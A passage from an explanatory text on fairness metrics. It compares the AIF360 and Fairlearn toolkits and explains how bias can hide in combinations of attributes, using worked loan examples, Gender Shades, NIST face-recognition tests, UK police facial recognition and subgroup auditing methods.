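- Average odds difference: ½ × [(FPR(u) − FPR(p)) + (TPR(u) − TPR(p))]

When the two groups fare equally, disparate impact is 1 and the other three metrics are 0. A negative difference, or a ratio below 1, means the privileged group does better.

The average odds difference can miss bias because a positive gap can cancel a negative one. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of the men who would repay and 30% of the men who would default, but 70% and 40% of the corresponding women. The model is worse at telling good and bad risks apart among women, yet the two gaps are −0.10 and +0.10, which average to 0. AIF360's documentation gives 0 as the value that indicates equal odds, which is wrong in cases like this. The library also has a version that averages the absolute values of the gaps,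 and a later addition, the equalized odds difference, that reports the larger gap. Both would give 0.10 here.

AIF360 uses the names "statistical parity difference" and "disparate impact" both for comparing the base rates of recorded outcomes in a data set and for comparing the rates at which a model makes favorable predictions. In Bellamy and colleagues' census example, the statistical parity difference between women and men was −0.20 before they had trained any model, because the share of women earning above $50,000 was 20 percentage points lower than the share of men. That figure describes the gap in recorded incomes, so it can't be used to tell whether a model would widen or narrow it.

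AIF360 also has measures of individual fairness. One of them, consistency, checks whether similar people get the same decision. Let ŷᵢ be 1 if the bank approves person i and 0 if it refuses:

consistency = 1 − average over all people of |ŷᵢ − average ŷ of i's neighbors|

The neighbors are, by default, the five people whose recorded features are most similar. If the bank approves an applicant and three of her five neighbors, she contributes a discrepancy of 0.4. A bank that approved everyone would score 1, as would a bank that refused everyone. The formula in AIF360's early documentation, taken literally, would give the first bank 0.2, because it uses the neighbors' total instead of their average. AIF360 measures similarity by the distance between two people's rows in the data, so whoever chose and scaled the columns has already decided, perhaps without noticing, which differences matter morally.

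The generalized entropy index borrows a measure of income inequality and applies it to the benefit each person gets from the model's mistakes. The benefit is

bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1

where yᵢ is 1 if the person would in fact repay. A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, an approval for someone who would default gives 2, and a refusal for someone who would repay gives 0. With μ as the average benefit and n as the number of people, the usual version of the index is

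index = (1 / 2n) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

The bank in the earlier example approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Its 200 decisions included 20 wrongful approvals and 20 wrongful refusals, so μ is 1. Each wrongful approval adds 3 to the sum and each wrongful refusal subtracts 1, which gives (60 − 20)/400, or 0.10.

One part of the index measures inequality between groups, using each group's average benefit. For the bank, that part is 0 despite the 20-point gap in approvals, because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals balance among the men and also among the women. If the model predicted perfectly, everyone would have a benefit of 1, and the whole index would be 0 even with that gap.

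### Seventy-one metrics from a handful of ideas

Bellamy and colleagues counted 71 metrics in the first release of AI Fairness 360. They argued that no single metric suits every context and that offering many lets users choose the right one. But the total includes plain accuracy, head counts and distances between original and altered records, none of which compares groups. Most of the others are calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

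Those counts give eight rates, in pairs that add up to 100%. For example, a lender that approves 80% of the people who would repay refuses the other 20%. For each rate, AIF360 can compute the value, the difference between the two groups and the ratio between them, which makes 24 numbers in all. Within a pair, the two differences are the same size with opposite signs, but the ratios can look very different. In the EEOC's arrest-record example, the ratio was 0.94 for acceptances and 2.5 for rejections.

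Some metrics also have several names. "Recall", "sensitivity" and "true positive rate" all refer to one function. The Theil index and the coefficient of variation are variants of the generalized entropy index. For the bank's decisions, the Theil index is 0.14, the coefficient of variation is 0.45 and the generalized entropy index is 0.10.

Nearly all the comparisons measure one of five things: whether groups get the favorable decision equally often, whether people with the same true outcome get it equally often in each group, whether the favorable label is equally reliable for each group, whether similar people get similar decisions, and how unevenly the model's mistakes spread benefits among individuals.

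In the IBM team's tests on the census data, four of the group metrics seemed to be correlated. The team repeated its experiments on 25 random splits of each data set, and the fairness metrics varied much more between splits than accuracy did. The uncertainty was largest for German Credit, a standard data set of 1,000 loan records. A user who tests a model only once on a data set of that size could easily have gotten a different result with another sample.

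The large menu also made the tool hard to use. An early design for IBM's demonstration website asked visitors to choose a data set, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics. Even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming. The team then had visitors choose only the data set, and showed them five metrics for two attributes. Colors marked the range considered fair, so visitors could see whether each result counted as fair, but they had chosen neither the metric nor the range.

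### Fairlearn's MetricFrame

Fairlearn has no privileged group. Its main tool, MetricFrame, calculates a performance metric on separate slices of the data (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023). The user supplies the true outcomes, the predictions, the "sensitive features" (Fairlearn's term for protected attributes) and any function that turns outcomes and predictions into a number, such as the selection rate, the accuracy or a cost formula the user has written. MetricFrame applies the function to everybody and then to each group separately, and puts the results in a table.

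The user can then reduce the table to one number in four ways:

- Difference between groups: the highest value minus the lowest.
- Ratio between groups: the lowest value divided by the highest.
- Difference from the overall value: the largest distance between any group and the population as a whole.
- Ratio to the overall value: the smallest ratio between any group and the whole population, always dividing the smaller number by the larger.

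Fairlearn also has ready-made functions for common fairness criteria. Its demographic parity difference is the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups. Its equalized odds difference is the larger of two such gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. These functions work with any number of groups. For the employer with four groups of applicants, Fairlearn would divide the lowest hiring rate by the highest and give a ratio of 0.75, without merging any groups.

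The reported gap between the highest and lowest values tends to grow as the number of groups rises, even if the model treats them all alike. This is because the extremes of many values are the most likely to be partly due to chance.

### The same loan decisions in both toolkits

The bank from the first section approved repayers of both sexes equally often, but 30% of the men and 13% of the women who would default. With women as AIF360's unprivileged group, the toolkits give these results:

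| Comparison | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in approval rates | Statistical parity difference: −0.20 | Demographic parity difference: 0.20 |
| Ratio of approval rates | Disparate impact: 0.67 | Demographic parity ratio: 0.67 |
| Ratio to the overall approval rate of 50% | No ready-made metric | Ratio to overall: 0.80 |
| Difference among people who would repay | Equal opportunity difference: 0 | True positive rate difference: 0 |
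| Difference among people who would default | False positive rate difference: −0.17 | False positive rate difference: 0.17 |
| Both error rates together | Average odds difference: −0.08 | Equalized odds difference: 0.17 |

Suppose the bank accepts gaps of up to 0.10 in error rates. The model passes on AIF360's average odds difference, which averages the two gaps, but fails on Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the two. It would also fail on AIF360's own equalized odds difference.

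The direction of the comparison can also change the result. If the user had named women as the privileged group, AIF360's disparate impact would be 60/40, or 1.5, and a check for values below 0.80 would miss the disparity. Fairlearn would still give 0.67, since it always divides the smaller rate by the larger. But that ratio doesn't show which group is worse off, so the user has to look at the table of group rates to find out.

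A bank that approves 60% of men and 40% of women has a ratio of 0.67 between the groups. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the overall approval rate is 50%. A bank that set Fairlearn to compare each group with the overall rate would then get 0.80 for women and could report that it had met the four-fifths threshold. This comparison makes the women's disadvantage look smaller because the overall rate includes their own low rate. The result also depends on how many women apply. With 900 men and 100 women, the overall rate would be 58% and the women's ratio to it 0.69, so the bank would fail the threshold with the same approval rates for each group.

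The toolkits also use different names for similar metrics. For two groups, AI Fairness 360's "disparate impact" and Fairlearn's "demographic parity ratio" both divide one group's selection rate by the other's, but only the first sounds like a legal finding. Weerts and colleagues cite criticism by Watkins and colleagues as their reason for keeping legal terms out of Fairlearn's documentation.

### Control features

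Fairlearn lets the user compare groups within the categories of a variable, such as income band, which it calls a control feature. Suppose the bank approves 70% of applicants with high incomes and 20% of those with low incomes, whatever their sex. If 80 of the 100 men but only 40 of the 100 women have high incomes, the bank approves 60 men and 40 women, as before. The overall difference in approval rates is still 0.20, but with income as a control feature, the difference is 0 in both bands.

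Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether income is a legitimate reason for the gap. *Intersecting Groups*, a page in Fairlearn's user guide, uses a similar loan example to explain why someone might want to compare groups within income bands. It also advises particular caution, since past discrimination may have affected who has a high income. A user can make almost any gap disappear by controlling for enough variables that also differ between the groups.

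### Fairness as a sociotechnical problem

Disputes over whether income is a fair control are one reason Fairlearn's developers call fairness "sociotechnical", meaning that unfairness comes from society as well as from software. Weerts and colleagues argue that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair, and they ask users to start with the harm a system might do to particular people. One kind, allocation harm, arises when a system gives out opportunities or resources. Their example is software that was less likely to recommend Black patients for extra care than white patients of similar health. Another kind, quality-of-service harm, occurs when a product works less well for some groups, as when an image-recognition program makes more errors on photographs of them.

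Fairlearn's user guide reflects this view by explaining how a measurement can miss what it is supposed to capture and describing problems with the popular data sets that Fairlearn includes. The developers also accept that an assessment may lead a team to argue against using a system at all. A user can still copy one number out of MetricFrame and ignore the guide. The contrast with IBM's project is partly one of emphasis, since Bellamy and colleagues wrote that their metrics "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness".

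### Maintainers, releases and similar toolkits

Fairlearn moved from Microsoft to independent governance in 2021, although three of its six maintainers in 2023 worked at Microsoft. Version 0.14.0 came out on June 7, 2026, less than eight months after 0.13.0, according to *fairlearn*, piwheels' listing of the package's releases. The release notes, *v0.14.0*, list mostly maintenance changes: support for newer versions of Python and the scientific library scipy, a bug fix and clearer documentation. The developers had already added a page for version 0.15.0 to Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide*.

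IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) has moved from the company's GitHub account to one called Trusted-AI. In August 2025, its project page still described the library as in development. The page listed 15 mitigation methods, up from nine in 2018, and support for Python 3.8 to 3.11. That range excludes Python 3.13, which Fairlearn 0.14.0 supports.

Two other toolkits do similar work. Aequitas came from the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy. Bellamy and colleagues described it in 2018 as an auditing tool for policymakers as well as data scientists, who could upload data to its website and use a "fairness tree" to help choose a metric. Its license did not then allow commercial use. Fairness Indicators, one of Google's TensorFlow tools, computes metrics for slices of the data, as Fairlearn does. It can also display them at several cutoffs at once, which is useful because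 a gap between groups may be small at one cutoff and large at another.

### Combined groups on request

Fairlearn and AIF360 can both test combined groups such as Black women, but only if the user specifies them. In Fairlearn, the user does this by supplying two or more sensitive features together. MetricFrame then makes a row for every combination and calculates differences and ratios across all of them. The table has no row for all women or all Black applicants, so comparisons of those groups need a separate run.

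The developers strongly suggest including a count of people in each combined group, because chance has more effect on small groups. In their example, two sensitive features divide 18 people into six combined groups of two to six people each. The true positive rate is 50% overall, 100% in one combined group and 0% in two others, so the difference between groups is the largest possible. Each of those three groups has two members, only one of whom is truly positive, so each extreme rate depends on the model's prediction for a single person. Even the recommended count can mislead here, because an error rate is calculated from only the truly positive or truly negative people in a group.

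Fairlearn can also estimate this uncertainty directly. Since *v0.10.0*, released in December 2023, its MetricFrame has included bootstrapping, which recalculates a metric on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. The same release added a worked example on combined groups in mental health care.

AIF360 offers several ways to test groups defined by a combination of attributes. One is for the user to define such a group by hand as the privileged or unprivileged group. An example in the early documentation compares men who have one value of age with a group of all women and the remaining men. This works for a combination the user already suspects, but each run compares only two groups and leaves out anyone in neither.

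A newer set of functions covers all the combinations. One of them, called "intersection", computes any metric for each combined group. The documentation for AIF360 applies it to the German Credit data and gives the share of each group with good credit. Adding the totals by sex and by age produces this table:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 58 of 105 (55%) | 52 of 85 (61%) | 110 of 190 (58%) |
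| Older | 143 of 205 (70%) | 447 of 605 (74%) | 590 of 810 (73%) |
| All | 201 of 310 (65%) | 499 of 690 (72%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

The ratio is 0.90 for women against men, 0.79 for younger against older people, and 0.75 for younger women against older men. These ratios are calculated from recorded outcomes, not a model's decisions, but the function works the same way on predictions.

Another function compares each combined group with everyone else, treating each group in turn as the privileged one. A positive statistical parity difference normally means that the unprivileged group does better. Here the unprivileged group is everyone else, so the +0.16 for younger women in the AIF360 documentation means that everyone else does better than younger women.

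The remaining options came from research on combined groups. Since its first year, AIF360 has had a version of the generalized entropy index that compares all combinations of the protected attributes in a data set. By version 0.3.0, it also included an audit for "rich subgroups", which can combine several attributes in one weighted rule, and differential fairness, which compares rates across many small groups. AIF360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* lists a bias scan, which searches for the group where a model's predictions are furthest from the actual outcomes. A user who runs only the statistical parity difference, first by sex and then by race, runs none of these checks.

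### A health-care comparison from 2026

In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared Fairlearn with their own package for testing medical models before hospitals use them. They measured each group's AUC, which measures how reliably the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't. When they used Fairlearn to check race alone, they found a gap of 0.031 between the best and worst groups. When they used RISED to check race, sex, age and insurance, they found a gap of 0.059. That exceeds RISED's default limit of 0.05, which the model would have met if they had checked only race.

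The 0.059 gap is between patients aged 75 and over, with an AUC of 0.923, and patients whose race is recorded as "Other", with an AUC of 0.982. Some patients belong to both groups, but each group is defined by a single attribute, so the gap isn't evidence of bias against a combined group. The larger figure comes from testing more attributes separately and then pooling the results. Fairlearn could also have produced it if the researchers had given it age and insurance as well as race.

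The evidence for the gap is also weak. The patients were synthetic, and only about 82 of the 2,000 in the test set had their race listed as "Other". The 95% confidence interval, 0.042 to 0.066, includes the limit, and RISED rated the result "inconclusive". Part of the gap may come from age rather than bias, because age was the model's strongest predictor and helps less in ranking patients who are all over 75. In a real data set of 99,492 hospital stays, RISED found a much larger AUC gap of 0.262, with an interval from 0.110 to 0.346, but Bellibatlu and colleagues did not report a race-only Fairlearn check for comparison.

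Testing combinations of attributes would have been difficult with so few patients. If race, sex and age were independent of one another, the test set would contain about 42 Black women aged 75 or over and about 13 women of that age whose race was "Other". RISED excludes groups of fewer than 30 from its verdict.

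## How bias hides in combinations of attributes: the findings of 2018

Two papers from 2018 gave computer scientists reason to doubt the US agencies' 1979 assumption that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to harm a subgroup. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that passes separate tests for race and sex but treats groups defined by both as unequally as possible. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial face-analysis products, and all three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on anyone else.

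Poor treatment of a group defined by a combination of attributes can be missed when results are broken down by one attribute at a time, either because good treatment of another group offsets it or because the group is too small to change the averages much.

### Cancellation

Suppose 400 people apply for loans, 100 from each of four combined groups, and the bank approves these numbers:

| | Men | Women | All |
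|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Testing by sex or by race alone gives an impact ratio of exactly 1. But when the groups combine sex and race, the ratio between the worst-treated and best-treated groups is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

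Kearns and colleagues give a more extreme example, an imaginary model that gives the positive label to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but zero for Black women. If true outcomes are random and unrelated to race or sex, comparing error rates by race or by sex doesn't reveal the bias either, because the true and false positive rates are also 50% for each of those groups.

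Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and note that it can happen by design or by accident. Perfect cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident, because being female would have to help white applicants exactly as much as it hurts Black applicants. Partial cancellation is more plausible, and they report that ordinary training methods produced similar violations on real data.

### Dilution

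The other way needs no opposite effects. Here a bank has 1,000 applicants and treats three of the four combined groups identically:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 225 of 450 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 425 of 850 (50%) |
| Black | 50 of 100 (50%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 61 of 150 (41%) |
| All | 275 of 550 (50%) | 211 of 450 (47%) | 486 of 1,000 (49%) |

In the loan table, the impact ratio is 0.94 for women compared with men and 0.81 for Black applicants compared with white applicants, so the bank passes the four-fifths rule for both sex and race. But the ratio is only 0.44 for Black women compared with any other combination of race and sex.

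Only one in nine of the women is Black, so Black women's 28-point shortfall lowers the approval rate for women by about 3 points. It lowers the rate for Black applicants by about 9 points, because one in three of them is a woman. The bank could refuse all 50 Black women and still pass the test by sex, with a ratio of 0.89. The test by race is more sensitive here, but the bank fails it only if it approves nine or fewer Black women.

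A significance test would do somewhat better. Chance alone would produce a racial gap this large only about one time in 28, so a careful analyst might look further. But the 41% rate for Black applicants would mislead the analyst, because it describes neither Black men nor Black women. If the bank responded by relaxing its standards for all Black applicants, it would also relax them for Black men, who don't have the problem.

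### Why the averages leave the combined rates open

Each single-attribute rate is a weighted average of combined rates, and many different sets of numbers have the same averages. Take one approval away from a Black woman and one from a white man, then give one each to a Black man and a white woman. The totals for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all stay the same. Repeating this swap, or reversing it, turns the loan table into very different tables:

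| Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 (0%) | 61 of 100 (61%) | 211 of 400 (53%) | 214 of 450 (48%) |
| 11 of 50 (22%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 225 of 450 (50%) |
| 50 of 50 (100%) | 11 of 100 (11%) | 161 of 400 (40%) | 264 of 450 (59%) |

In every row, the bank approves 47% of women, 50% of men, 41% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. Someone who saw only those four rates could not tell whether the bank had refused every Black woman or approved them all.

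Single-attribute results reveal less about combined groups as the number of attributes grows. With two yes-or-no attributes and known group sizes, there are four combined rates to find, but the single-attribute results give only three independent numbers. With ten such attributes, there are 1,024 combined rates and only 11 independent numbers.

A group's average limits how much the rate for a subgroup can vary when the subgroup makes up a large share of the group and the average is extreme. If a bank approves 95% of all women and half of the women are Black, it refused at most 10% of the Black women. In other cases, estimating the subgroup's rate requires assumptions about how the attributes relate to each other and to the model's decisions.

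### Bounds from single-attribute fairness

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, worked out one such set of assumptions. Race and sex must be independent among all applicants, so that knowing someone's race tells you nothing about their sex. They must also be independent among the people the bank approves, and among those it refuses. It then follows from the rules of probability that

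P(approved | Black woman) = P(approved) × [P(approved | Black) / P(approved)] × [P(approved | woman) / P(approved)]

Under these conditions, impact ratios multiply. If the ratio is 0.85 for women against men and 0.85 for Black against white applicants, it is 0.72 for Black women against white men. So a model can pass the four-fifths rule on each attribute and fail on the combination, even when Black women face no disadvantage beyond the combined effects of race and sex. With ten attributes and a ratio of 0.95 on each, the ratio of the worst-treated combination to the best would be 0.60. Molina and Loiseau use logarithms of the ratios, which can be added instead of multiplied.

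Neither example above meets the conditions. In the cancellation table, race and sex are independent among all applicants but not among approved ones, where 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants are men. Multiplying the ratios gives an estimate of 1 for this table, where the true figure is 0.67, and 0.76 for the loan table, where the true figure is 0.44. Molina and Loiseau consider the conditions too strong to expect in practice.

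They therefore proved a bound that allows for some dependence. Pick a decision at random, pick two people who received it, and compare how often their two combined groups receive that decision. For at least a share 1 − δ of such comparisons, the gap between the logarithms of the two rates is no larger than

2√2 × s* / √δ + the sum of the single-attribute gaps

Here s* measures how far the data depart from the two independence conditions, and is zero when both hold. In the cancellation table, the single-attribute gaps are zero and s* is about 0.20. With δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the ratio is at least 0.17 in nine comparisons out of ten. The worst ratio in the table is 0.67, so this bound is not much help.

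A guarantee that covers 90% of comparisons could leave out every comparison between a Black woman and someone from another group, because these would make up only about 9% of the comparisons in the loan table.

Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on 1990 US census data covering about 2.5 million people, using a model that predicted poverty and 12 sets of eight protected attributes. On average, the sum of the single-attribute gaps was reasonably close to the true worst gap between combined groups, though they describe their bounds as "not very effective". In artificial data with ten attributes and randomly generated probabilities, the sum was close to zero because the differences between combined groups averaged out. The sum is therefore a usable first estimate for data like the census, but a low sum does not show that a model is unbiased.

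### Two meanings of intersectional bias

"Intersectional bias" can mean that a combined group, such as Black women, is treated worse (a combined gap), or that the group does worse than the separate effects of race and sex add up to (an excess gap). To calculate the excess gap for Black women, the shortfalls of white women and Black men relative to white men are both subtracted from the white men's rate. The excess gap is how far the Black women's rate falls below the result.

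| Approval rates | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gap to white men | Sum of separate gaps | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third bank | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Loan table | 50% | 50% | 50% | 22% | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Cancellation table | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 | −40 | 40 |

At the third bank, the combined gap of 20 points is the sum of the race penalty and the sex penalty, so there is no excess gap. In the loan table, neither penalty exists on its own, so the whole gap is excess. In the cancellation table, Black women are approved at the same rate as white men, while Black men and white women are each approved at a rate 20 points higher.

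The size of an excess gap depends on whether the analyst adds differences or multiplies ratios. Suppose a bank approves 80% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 20% of Black women. Subtracting both 40-point gaps from 80% gives an expected approval rate of 0% for Black women, so they do better than expected. Multiplying 80% by the two ratios, each one half, gives an expected rate of 20%, so there is no excess gap. An analyst who reports an excess gap has to say which calculation they used.

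For someone the bank has refused, the size of the combined gap matters more than its make-up, but the excess gap is more useful for choosing a remedy. Removing the race penalty and the sex penalty one at a time would solve the third bank's problem, but the loan table has no separate penalties to remove. Experiments are needed to test whether single-attribute corrections are enough in practice.

### Gender Shades

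Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. The products guessed whether a face in a photograph was male or female, but did not identify the person. Existing photo collections were poorly suited for this test. In IJB-A, a US government collection of 500 public figures, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

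The researchers therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin color. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the collection.

A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and include people of many skin tones. They judged gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products used only two.

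The products misclassified these percentages of each group:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

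The paper labels these figures "1 − PPV", but the Microsoft and IBM figures average correctly across groups only if they are shares of the people in each group. The Face++ figures contain another error, because 6.0% and 0.8% cannot average to 4.7%.

All three products made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the gap was larger than the separate effects of sex and skin type would predict. Adding those two effects to the error rate for lighter-skinned men gives a predicted rate for darker-skinned women of 7.7% for Microsoft, 5.9% for Face++ and 18.8% for IBM. The actual rates were higher by 13, 29 and 16 percentage points, respectively. Multiplying ratios of error rates instead would not work for Microsoft, because its product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and the ratios would require dividing by zero.

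This is weaker evidence that bias can hide completely, because tests by sex or by skin type alone would have exposed large gaps in every product. But those tests would have understated how badly the products did on darker-skinned women, and for Face++ they would have wrongly suggested a problem with darker-skinned men.

Nearly all the lighter-skinned people in the collection were European, so differences between the countries' photographs might explain some of the results. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of consistent quality. Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no errors on anyone else. The comparison with lighter-skinned women is weak because there were only about 27 of them. Buolamwini and Gebru also cautioned that skin color itself might not be the cause, since darker skin may be correlated with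 facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

### The companies' replies and the second audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their updates and stressed the importance of more varied training data. Face++ gave the most limited response, at least in English.

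Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst combined groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. At IBM it was still 16.7, down from 34.4. Overall error also fell at all three companies.

IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas the auditors found 17%. The auditors counted every prediction, while IBM had counted only those with a confidence score of at least 99%.

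Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. This fits the idea that public naming prompted the other companies to act, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The named companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait, because although they did not have the photograph collection, the paper described how to rebuild it.

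### Official tests of face recognition

Guessing a person's gender and identifying the person are different tasks, and progress on one may not carry over to the other. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. They wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The false match rates were regularly highest for African American women.

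NIST now routinely reports on combined groups. Its *FRTE Demographics* divides people by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, which makes 50 groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall rate of false matches is 3 in 100,000, then reports the best and worst rates and the ratio between them. False matches can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, for example because a group was rare in the training data. Missed matches depend much more on lighting and camera angle.

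The German company Cognitec's facial recognition algorithms performed worst on West African women aged 65 and over. The false match rate for this group fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with a 2024 one, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The 2024 rate is still more than 160 times the overall rate that NIST sets. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups remained across the field.

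British police use a 2020 version of Cognitec's software to search about 19 million photographs of people they have detained. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated it with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police images. In 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any match was false. With the similarity threshold at 0.8, these shares of searches produced a false match:

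| | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The 5.5% rate for Black people averages the rates for Black men and Black women, which differ by a factor of about 25. The laboratory found this difference statistically significant, but it is based on 51 men and 60 women, with roughly ten searches for each person. A false match puts at risk someone already in the database, whose photograph comes up in a search for someone else.

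Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test, but the software then found the right person in only 92% of the searches where that person was in the database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts this rate at over 99% for the setting police use, which suggests a threshold below 0.9. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reported that forces had successfully pressed to keep the less accurate system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

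In response to the evaluation, the Home Office said that trained staff check every possible match and that police treat matches as intelligence, not evidence. It had bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), they found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match.

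In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests from mistaken matches as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, but the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

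## Searching every combination for the worst-treated group, 2016 to 2026

Anyone who suspects that a bank's model treats Black women badly can check by counting their approvals. Checking every possible group this way soon becomes impractical. With six yes-or-no attributes, a group's description can set each one to yes, no or open. "Black women over 40", for example, leaves three open. This gives 3⁶ = 729 descriptions, or 728 groups without the one that covers everybody. Of these, 64 (2⁶) specify all six attributes. Ten attributes give 59,048 groups.

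The count rises faster when attributes have more than two values. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, let a group include any set of an attribute's values, such as people in their twenties or their sixties. Four attributes with five values each then produce about 920,000 groups, and a fifth raises that to nearly 29 million. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, searched a census data set that has 56 million groups even without grouping an attribute's values together. It covers 138,554 people and 12 protected attributes, so there are about 400 groups for every person.

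Searching every possible set of people would not make sense, because any model that makes mistakes is maximally unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule about protected attributes can describe. One kind of rule joins conditions with "and", as in "Black and female". Another kind, a weighted rule, gives points for each attribute and includes everyone whose total reaches a cutoff.

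### Group share times gap

For a chosen collection of groups, Kearns and colleagues call a model γ-fair if every group satisfies

group's share of the population × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate| ≤ γ

In the loan table from the previous section, the bank approved 48.6% of its 1,000 applicants but only 11 of the 50 Black women, or 22%. Their score is their share of applicants times the gap between the two approval rates, or 0.05 × 0.266 = 0.013. At the overall rate, about 24 of them would have received loans. The shortfall of 13 loans equals 1.3% of all applicants, which matches the score.

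| Group | Share | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.05 | 0.266 | 0.0133 |
| All Black applicants | 0.15 | 0.079 | 0.0119 |
| All women | 0.45 | 0.017 | 0.0077 |
| White men | 0.45 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |

The gap for Black women is more than three times the gap for all Black applicants, but the two scores are nearly the same. If the bank refused all 50 Black women, their score would be only 0.024, which is within a limit of γ = 0.025. A group that makes up 1% of the population cannot score above 0.01.

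Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, describe the weighting by group size as a compromise made because estimates for small groups are less accurate. But a refused applicant is harmed just as much when few people share her attributes, and whoever sets γ also decides how small a group the audit may ignore.

Kearns and colleagues define a second version for false positive rates, which multiplies the gap in those rates by the share of the population that is both in the group and truly negative.

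### Auditing as a prediction task

Suppose an auditor can see each applicant's race, sex and loan decision, but not their income or anything else the model used. The auditor tries to predict the decisions from race and sex. If some rule does better than guessing, race and sex must be related to the decisions, and the rule points to a group with an unusual approval rate.

The cancellation table shows how this works. The bank approved half of the 400 applicants, so guessing "approved" for everyone is right 50% of the time. Now predict refusal for Black women and approval for everyone else. This is right about 60 Black women and 160 other applicants, or 55% of the total. Black women's score is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, exactly half of the five-point improvement. When the overall approval rate is 50%, the same relationship holds for any group with a below-average rate:

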